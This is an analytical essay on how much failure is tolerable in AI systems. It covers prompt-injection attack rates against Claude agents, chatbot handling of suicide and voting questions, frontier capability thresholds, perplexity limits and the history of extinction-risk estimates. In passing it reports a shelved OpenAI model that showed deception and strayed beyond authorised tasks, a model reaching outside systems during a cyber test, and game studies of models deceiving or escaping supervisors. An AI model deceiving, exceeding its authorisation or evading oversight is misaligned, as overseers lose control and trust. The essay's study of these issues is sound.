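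The retest of Opus 4.5 is the best argument for not setting a limit. With the strongest safeguards of November 2025, the model let through 1.4% of attacks on the old test but 16.7% on the new one. The settings differed slightly, since the old test ran without extended reasoning, but most of the gap probably comes from better attacks. A company with a 2% limit in November 2025 would have approved a product that failed against one in six of the stronger attacks. Anthropic retired the old test once its newer models blocked every attack in it, but a company with a fixed limit to meet would have had a reason to keep using it.

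The rate also depends on whether one counts successful attempts or scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. When Opus 5 worked as a programming agent without added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts against it succeeded. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 13 of them, or about a third. VentureBeat reported a similar gap for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through the screen. The success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% within 25 attempts, so some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others.

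Anthropic argues that real attackers seldom get to practise on their target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points support using the rate per attempt. But an attacker who finds one message that works can send it to thousands of people, so successes may come in clusters.

None of the 1,290 browser attacks worked against Opus 5 with all safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal because OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The zero-failure bound puts the true failure rate below about 1 in 430. But each of the 129 scenarios was attempted ten times, and attempts at the same scenario have a lot in common. Counting only the scenarios loosens the bound to about 1 in 43. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test.

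The 0.08% rate for Opus 4.8 comes from one success in 1,290 attempts. In its safety advice to users, Anthropic gives the rate as "less than 0.08%", probably from the same test. Even if every attempt was independent, one success in 1,290 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.4%.

The safeguards have two layers, one that checks the content coming in and one that checks the actions going out. Anthropic says this makes them fail independently. An unfamiliar kind of attack could still get past both, but Anthropic measured the two layers together, so its figures, unlike the aircraft calculations, don't rely on independent failures.

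Users can't work out their risk of a successful attack from these rates alone, because it also depends on how many attacks their agent encounters. If an agent encounters four a year, the chance of at least one success in a year is 38% at the pilot's rate of 11.2% and 1.2% at Fable 5's rate of 0.3%. Among a million such users, Fable 5's rate would still mean about 12,000 successful attacks a year. Anthropic reports that all the successful attacks on Fable 5 were in low-severity scenarios.

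### Conversations about suicide and psychosis

People agree on what counts as a failure by a browser agent, but to judge a chatbot's reply to someone in distress, they first have to decide what a good answer would be.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare. If its detection method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would add about 800,000 people to the count.

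OpenAI then tested its models on conversations it had chosen because they were difficult. An updated GPT-5 met the desired standard in 91% of those about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version people had been using until then. For psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the share rose from 27% to 92%.

OpenAI set the standard itself, with advice from more than 170 mental health clinicians. It wrote guides to good and bad responses, which automated graders applied. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the difference between 91% and 92% means little. The jump from 27% is far too large to be explained by disagreement among raters.

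If each of the 1.2 million people had one exchange a week as difficult as those in the test, a 9% failure rate would mean 108,000 poor responses a week. The true number could be lower, because ordinary conversations are easier, or higher, because someone in a crisis may write many messages. A poor response is also not necessarily dangerous, since it might only leave out a helpline number.

OpenAI said it would add psychosis, mania and emotional dependence on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for future models. It already tested for suicide and self-harm. It didn't announce a score below which it would hold a model back.

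### Answers about how to vote

Errors are easier to count when the questions are about voting, because anyone can look up the answers. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, just before the US midterm elections, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged 7% or 8%.

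Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. In these replies, neither company said how many errors would be too many.

Anthropic reports far better scores on its own election tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test with 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones. Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of the harmful requests, or all but about one, and refused none of the legitimate ones. But this test measures whether the model helps people manipulate an election, so a model that gave voters the wrong registration deadline could still get a perfect score.

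### What has stopped a release

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

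So the company has a standard strict enough to make it give up a product. But only the kind of failure has become public, not a rate, and outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed the standard narrowly or by a wide margin. They also can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, met the same standard or a revised one. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that stricter requirements were slowing its releases and that it now reviews each model before staff can use it and again before the public can.

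Publishing a limit doesn't guarantee that a company will be more disciplined. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, while OpenAI stopped a model without having published a numerical limit.

System cards contain hundreds of failure rates, mostly for comparison. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic compares the model's resistance to prompt injection with that of older Claude models and competitors' models. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer can use this to choose between products, but the card doesn't give a rate at which Anthropic would have held Opus 5 back. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) made a similar complaint about Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge, asking what higher number would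 have triggered stronger measures. He thinks the company's judgements usually turn out well anyway.

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a tolerable failure rate either, since companies choose their own criteria. Insurers have a reason to set one, because they pay for failures, but at least one policy uses the product's own earlier performance as the limit. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that the policy, from the start-up Armilla and sold through insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers losses from AI tools that underperform. It could pay out, for example, if a chatbot that had been right 95% of the time fell to 85%, but a chatbot that had always been right 85% of the time would be performing as expected.

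### Better than the last model

One defence of releasing a model without a limit on its failure rate is that it fails less often than the model it replaces. This argument is strong when the new model simply replaces the old one, because holding it back would leave people using a model that fails more often.

Comparison with an older product is a weaker basis for judging a failure rate when the product is of a new kind. In August 2025 Anthropic compared the 11.2% success rate of attacks on its browser extension with the higher rate for its older tool for controlling a computer. But many users in the extension's pilot would otherwise have dealt with their email themselves, and people don't usually follow an instruction in a message to delete their inbox.

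The result can also depend on the choice of predecessor. In a test of 112 malicious computer tasks, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7%, exactly as many as Mythos 5. Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in between, refused 93.75%. Mythos 5.1 therefore failed to refuse 16 tasks, which is no worse than Mythos 5 but more than twice as many as Opus 5. (Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards that it uses in its products.)

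Models also don't improve on everything at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model resisted prompt injection at least about as well as Opus 5 on every test. It helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight each kind of failure gets, and a company that judges its models by overall progress can choose the weights after seeing the results.

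Harm can also increase while the failure rate falls if people use the product more. Taken at face value, the fall from 11.2% to 0.3% is a 37-fold improvement. The pilot had 1,000 users, so if more than about 37,000 people use the extension as heavily, the expected number of successful attacks is higher than in the pilot. The newer test is harder, so the real improvement is probably larger than 37-fold, but Anthropic has also opened the extension to every paid plan and given the agent more freedom. In 2025 the extension asked for approval by default, but it can now approve its own actions if an automatic check finds them safe.

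### Benefits that outweigh the failures

The other defence is that a product with many failures can still do more good than harm. How convincing this is depends on what people would do without the product, which differs a lot between the three cases.

Some people who confide in a chatbot about suicide have nobody else to talk to. A company could cut its rate of bad responses to nearly zero by ending every such conversation at once, but that would probably leave some of them worse off. A sensible limit would therefore have to count conversations the chatbot cuts off as failures too, much as a medical test needs limits on both sensitivity and specificity. OpenAI's figures show how often responses meet its standard, but not whether the people who receive them are better off than they would have been without ChatGPT.

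A user who saves an hour a day with a browser agent also bears much of the risk, and can decide whether it is worth taking. To decide, the user needs to know the failure rate per month of use, which Anthropic doesn't give. The user also can't consent to the risk on behalf of other people whose private messages are in the user's inbox.

The defence is weakest for voting. Election offices publish dates and polling places for free, so a chatbot saves the voter a minute or two, while a wrong answer can make them lose their vote. A chatbot could keep most of the benefit by sending people to the official page, so it is hard to see what would justify one wrong answer in seven, let alone one in three.

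## Frontier developers and catastrophic risk: capability thresholds in place of rates

Anthropic could measure how often attacks on its browser agent succeed by running 1,290 of them, but it can't measure how often a chatbot helps someone start a pandemic this way, because a single case would be a disaster. For harms on this scale, most developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) set capability thresholds instead of stating the highest probability of harm they would accept. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has to add stronger safeguards. A common threshold is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

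At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other measures, and the best-known frameworks use capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these thresholds as capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. The developers have therefore made some judgement about tolerable risk, but outsiders see only the resulting capability threshold.

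### The case for starting from risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that companies should also write down how much risk they will tolerate. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, a company might cap, in percentage points, how much its model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. A company that releases a model accepts some such increase whether or not it sets a threshold.

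Their main argument is that people care about risk itself, and the alternatives are only proxies for it. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, and the EU AI Act uses it to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but it is a poor guide to danger. Capabilities are a better guide, but the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well society has prepared. A company that ignores these factors may restrict a model that would have done little harm.

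Risk thresholds also express different dangers in the same units. Suppose a company's biology threshold allows models that add 50 expected deaths a year, while its cyber threshold allows only half a death. Nobody would choose that difference on purpose, but it is hard to notice if the company compares only test scores. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would reveal it even without a risk threshold. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company with a finished model and a launch date to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

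The objections are serious. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are very unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a number has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards may cost and what to do about uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which a company

1. sets a risk threshold,
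2. works out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and which safeguards would bring it back down, and
3. bases its decisions mainly on the resulting capability thresholds.

They want the risk threshold to inform these decisions without settling them, and think regulators are the most legitimate people to set it. It isn't obvious how much a threshold helps in this role, because an estimate too unreliable to decide a release is also an unreliable basis for a capability threshold. The best argument for the compromise is that the company has to write down its assumptions, so other people can challenge them.

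### From a tolerable risk to a test score

SaferAI, a French non-profit, proposed a more detailed version of this chain in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). A company starts from a risk tolerance and translates it into pairs of indicators, one measuring how dangerous the model is and the other how well the safeguards work. If the danger indicator passes a set value, the safeguard indicator has to reach a set value too.

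In this example with invented figures, a company will tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model enables a biological attack. It estimates that 100 people a year would try to use the model for this, and that the model without safeguards would give each of them a 1% chance of success. That makes one expected attack a year, so the safeguards must stop 99.9% of these people. The company then needs to test whether the model is that helpful, for example by measuring how often novices complete a simulated version of the work with its assistance. If their completion rate exceeds the chosen threshold, the company can't release the model until it has shown that no more than one attacker in 1,000 gets past the safeguards. By the zero-failure bound, that takes 3,000 simulated attackers with none getting past.

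The weak point is the number of attackers, which is close to a guess, and a tenfold error in it changes the number of trials needed tenfold. If there are 10 attackers instead of 100, stopping 99% is enough, and 300 clean trials will show it. If there are 1,000, the safeguards have to stop 99.99%, and the company needs 30,000 clean trials. A company that simply declares its safeguards adequate also assumes a number of attackers, but nobody can see what it is.

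Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for setting usable thresholds early, on limited data and with a margin for error, instead of waiting for perfect ones. One natural measure for such a threshold is uplift, the amount by which access to a model raises people's success at a dangerous task. The Frontier Model Forum describes measuring uplift by having novices attempt a simulated version of the task, some with the model and some without.

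The size of such a trial limits which thresholds a company can check. If 20% of novices succeed without the model, a trial needs about 54 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%, and about 1,100 in each to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 25%. A limit of 25 percentage points is therefore much easier to test than a limit of five, but that is no reason to think it safe. Its meaning also depends on the starting point, since a rise of 25 points multiplies a 1% success rate by 26 but a 50% rate by only 1.5.

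### Three frameworks

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The last column shows how much AI would have to speed up AI research to reach a threshold.

| Developer | What triggers stronger safeguards | When the remaining risk is acceptable | Who decides | Speed-up |
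|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed capabilities and uses | When its benefits justify it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Twice the earlier rate |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability levels | When it is "sufficiently minimized" | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Five times the 2024 rate, for "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" | When a safety case shows it is manageable | Internal governance bodies | "Substantially" above historical rates |

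None of the three companies gives a maximum probability of catastrophe, but they do give some idea of its severity. OpenAI describes it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19. A company could comply with the same text whether it accepted a 1 in 100 chance of such an event or only a 1 in 10 million chance.

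The speed-up thresholds are numerical, but they measure progress rather than harm. If AI made research three times as fast, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's "Critical" one. Anthropic explains that faster progress could bring all the other dangers sooner, but in its definition it gives no reason for setting the threshold at double instead of triple.

A capability threshold works best when a test can show whether a model has crossed it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off and faced no active defenders. The institute said this supported OpenAI's decision to rate both as "Critical" for cyberattacks. No outside body could have confirmed an estimate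 of how much damage criminals would do with the models. But the result doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Under OpenAI's framework, a "Critical" model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, even during development, and OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient.

By then OpenAI was already replacing the framework. In August, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cyber test, it had called its rules outdated and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November it announced that it had introduced safety cases, which should force it to set out its reasoning. OpenAI still has to decide what counts as safe enough, because a safety case is only an argument that a system meets a standard somebody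 has chosen.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, was closer to a fixed limit than the present one is. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place or pause. The company dropped that promise in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards its policy would eventually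 have required, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

The first reason weakens the argument of Koessler and colleagues, who recommended capability thresholds because they are easier to evaluate than risk. They probably still are, but Anthropic could measure what a model knows about biology and still not say whether a novice could use the model to build a weapon.

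Anthropic now lists what it will do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the world may become less safe, because the least careful developers then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

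According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed such promises from any developer.

The argument about competitors is coherent, but every company can make it at once. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk because the other four models are available anyway, even if the five together add a great deal. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. When a decision to go ahead relies heavily on it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must also approve the company's risk report. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has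 a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise doesn't apply in a close race, which is what Anthropic expects.

### A threshold met on expectation

The speed-up threshold was in use within months. Under the July policy, it is met if Anthropic would "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, and AI's own contribution to research is a plausible reason. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of earlier progress into one. If better algorithms and more computing power used to make training nine times as effective each year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective each year.

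On 5 November 2026 the evaluator METR, which had seen internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that help from AI probably explained most of the difference. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. The company said it had based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

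The timing suggests that METR's work mattered, but doesn't prove it. The words "or expect" mattered because without them, Anthropic could have waited for proof that current models had doubled the pace, which might have come too late to be useful with progress this fast. But outsiders can hardly check an expectation. They can't check much of the observed evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

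Meeting the threshold means that at least one outside reviewer has to examine any risk report with significant redactions, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company also plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that the threshold didn't require. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

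### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU has tried to make such frameworks more uniform. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

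For each of these, a company must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and it may add other measures, including estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must then justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it may release the model only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that miss some of the model's abilities, for later improvements and for safeguards that people get around. Suppose a company thinks that a score of 60% on a virology test marks a dangerous tier, but its testers might miss 8 points of the model's real ability and later improvements might add 7. It should then act when the model scores 45%.

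The Code doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how wide the margin must be. It goes further than the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by requiring the company to justify its criteria as well as have them. That justification could include a probability, but the Code doesn't require one.

Some signatories have responded with separate documents for regulators. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets European and Californian law. OpenAI (2026) says that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation for managing its most serious risks. In the new document, "systemic" risk covers both the EU's legal definition and California's, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a higher threshold, starting at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic also keeps its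 legal compliance separate, and its scaling policy uses "catastrophic" without a figure. xAI instead dropped its two published limits from its framework, which borrows the Code's vocabulary.

A company can sign the Code and still have a poor reputation for safety. Mistral, the leading European developer, signed it in 2025 and came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Mistral and xAI both received failing grades. Anthropic had the highest grade overall, and OpenAI led on risk assessment. The index covers more than the Code does, so a failing grade isn't evidence that a company has broken its promises under it.

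### What 166 experts agreed on

If neither companies nor regulators will name a tolerable risk, researchers could ask experts. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a five-point scale. All questions were optional, and only about 113 people answered the last ones. The researchers also held a public consultation.

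The participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted different kinds of threshold for different purposes, such as deciding whether a model needs closer scrutiny or whether its developer should pause. They also thought that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that companies should publicly disclose when a model exceeds one. They worried that conflicts of interest might lead companies to underestimate risks to stay below a limit. Of the eight qualities they were asked about, being quantitative seems to have had the least support, judging by their order in the paper's chart.

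Participants wanted thresholds to have a justification but couldn't agree on the central question of what would justify a particular one. The candidates included expert opinion, people's preferences, cost-benefit analysis, and limits from other industries.

The results should be treated with some caution. Schuett also co-wrote the case for risk thresholds, and the survey drew on that work for its definitions. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, an omission that may have suggested to participants that they are. Some participants expressed doubt without being asked. The survey also predates Anthropic's two years of trouble with its own thresholds, and knowing about that trouble might have changed some answers.

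### A limit measured in perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. The suggested yardstick, from *Perplexity and Intelligence* by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), is how well a model predicts text, which is easier to measure than either capability or risk.

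Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. If a model gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of p₁ to p_N, its loss is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, so a limit on capability is a floor that developers agree not to go below.

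*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Manheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He extrapolated this range from recent progress and says he doesn't know what the abilities will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He hasn't said exactly where that limit should be. If developers adopt 0.68 because it was the figure in the original post, they will be using a forecast as a safety standard.

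The measure is appealing because it has tracked progress for years while one benchmark after another became too easy. But it is less directly related to harm than a capability threshold is. Nobody can tell from a loss of 0.69 whether a model can help build a weapon. The measure also doesn't fit Altman and Brockman's aim of limiting AI relative to people, since even the language models of 2022 predicted text better than humans do.

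Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Manheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would solve this part of the problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could quite easily test all companies' models on a shared set of texts.

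A bigger difficulty is that perplexity measures only the results of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to reason and carry out tasks. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit set in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

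Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on pretraining would slow AI progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a year of progress would take nearly two years under a limit. It might not hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

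That is one of the objections in Anthropic's reply of 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. As Lorica notes, that kind of training has its own alignment problems, and companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

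Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. They also worry that unused discoveries would accumulate while a limit was in place and allow a sudden jump once somebody lifted or broke it. They still support the proposal because it would give people more time, and developers could close the loopholes later. They want a reasonable third party to judge whether companies comply, and Pachocki's post doesn't name one.

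## The chance of human extinction: three in a million

The capability thresholds that AI developers publish don't include a maximum acceptable chance of human extinction. People who want such a figure often refer to the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project, is supposed to have let the test go ahead because the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million.

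### An interview and a missing calculation

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could set off nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen, starting a reaction that would spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was about to take charge of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to Compton. Hans Bethe, later the head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, did a calculation and found the idea "incredibly unlikely", he told Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

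The number did not appear in print until March 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for *American Weekly*. According to her account, as summarised in Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Compton had decided to stop the test if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less.

Later writers disagree on the three-in-a-million figure. Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, which is ten times larger than three in a million, and calls the story apocryphal.

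The obvious source for the calculation, a 1946 Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, gives no figure for the probability that air would ignite, and Kent found nothing in it from which anyone could derive one. The three physicists compared the energy that a heated region of air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. According to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses were always greater, even though they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They expressed the margin as a safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, rather than as a probability. They also mentioned a "distant probability" that air might burn in some more complicated way, but didn't quantify it.

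Bethe denied the story several times, but his explanations differed. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 1991 he said that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still worried. In 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected an article that made him look reckless with the future of humanity. That is reasonable, though Compton's silence is weak evidence for the exact figure. Compton also said in the interview that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. That seems to rule out accepting even a tiny chance of extinction, especially since Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test.

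### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have revived the story for AI. Engels, Tegmark and colleagues define the "Compton constant" as the probability that people lose control of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

Their paper is about using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. They had language models play games in which one model tried to deceive or escape and another tried to stop it, and rated the players on a scale like the one used in chess. On that scale, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent would win about ten games in 11. When the supervised model was 400 points stronger than its supervisor, they estimated that supervision would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. They describe the games as simplified and hope that more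 realistic ones will eventually make it possible to calculate the constant. According to PC Gamer, Tegmark has already put the danger at 90%.

Compton had a limit to compare his estimate with, but Engels and colleagues propose an estimate without a limit. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the constant because it's "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", and he hopes a method shared by several companies would create political pressure for safety. Even if the companies all arrived at 2%, somebody would still have to decide whether that was too high.

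They would also have to decide what the 2% applied to. Compton's figure was for a single explosion, whereas companies might build and supervise powerful AI systems again and again. If each round has a probability p of permanent loss of control and the rounds are a time τ apart, Engels and colleagues calculate that the chance of still being in control falls to one half after

τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

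If p is three in a million, that is about 231,000 rounds. They would take about 4,400 years at one round a week, but less than four and a half years at a thousand a week.

### How physicists judged a collider safe

In 1999 some people worried that the RHIC, a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the matter around it into more of the same and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Two teams used this evidence and observations of stars to calculate upper bounds on the risk.

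Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that both teams had called their bounds adequate without asking how low a bound needed to be. He didn't dispute the theory. The first team, Busza and colleagues, derived several bounds under different assumptions. One bound allowed a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth, and the team wrote that it left "a comfortable margin of error". The second team, Dar and colleagues, derived a bound of two in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years. They called this "safe and stringent" and added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. But 500 million years is 50 million runs of ten years each. At two in 100 million per run, the expected number of catastrophes is one, so the bound allows a 63% chance that the Earth would be destroyed in that time.

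The Moon argument was also weaker than it looked. The first team's bounds were set at the risk where the Moon would have met one dangerous strangelet on average, and at that risk it would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound is the risk at which three failures would be expected, so the team's bounds would be three times as high.

After Kent complained, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases and wrote that they did not try to decide what an acceptable limit would be. Kent believed that the US government had already authorised the experiments, partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

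### Expected deaths

To judge such bounds, Kent multiplied the probability of catastrophe p by the number of people alive, N:

expected deaths = p × N

A risk of two in 100 million gives 120 expected deaths with the six billion people of 2003, and 166 with today's population of roughly 8.3 billion. Kent argued that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. People normally regard a gamble with a huge loss as at least as bad as losing the average amount for certain, so the government shouldn't have accepted the gamble either. The head of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

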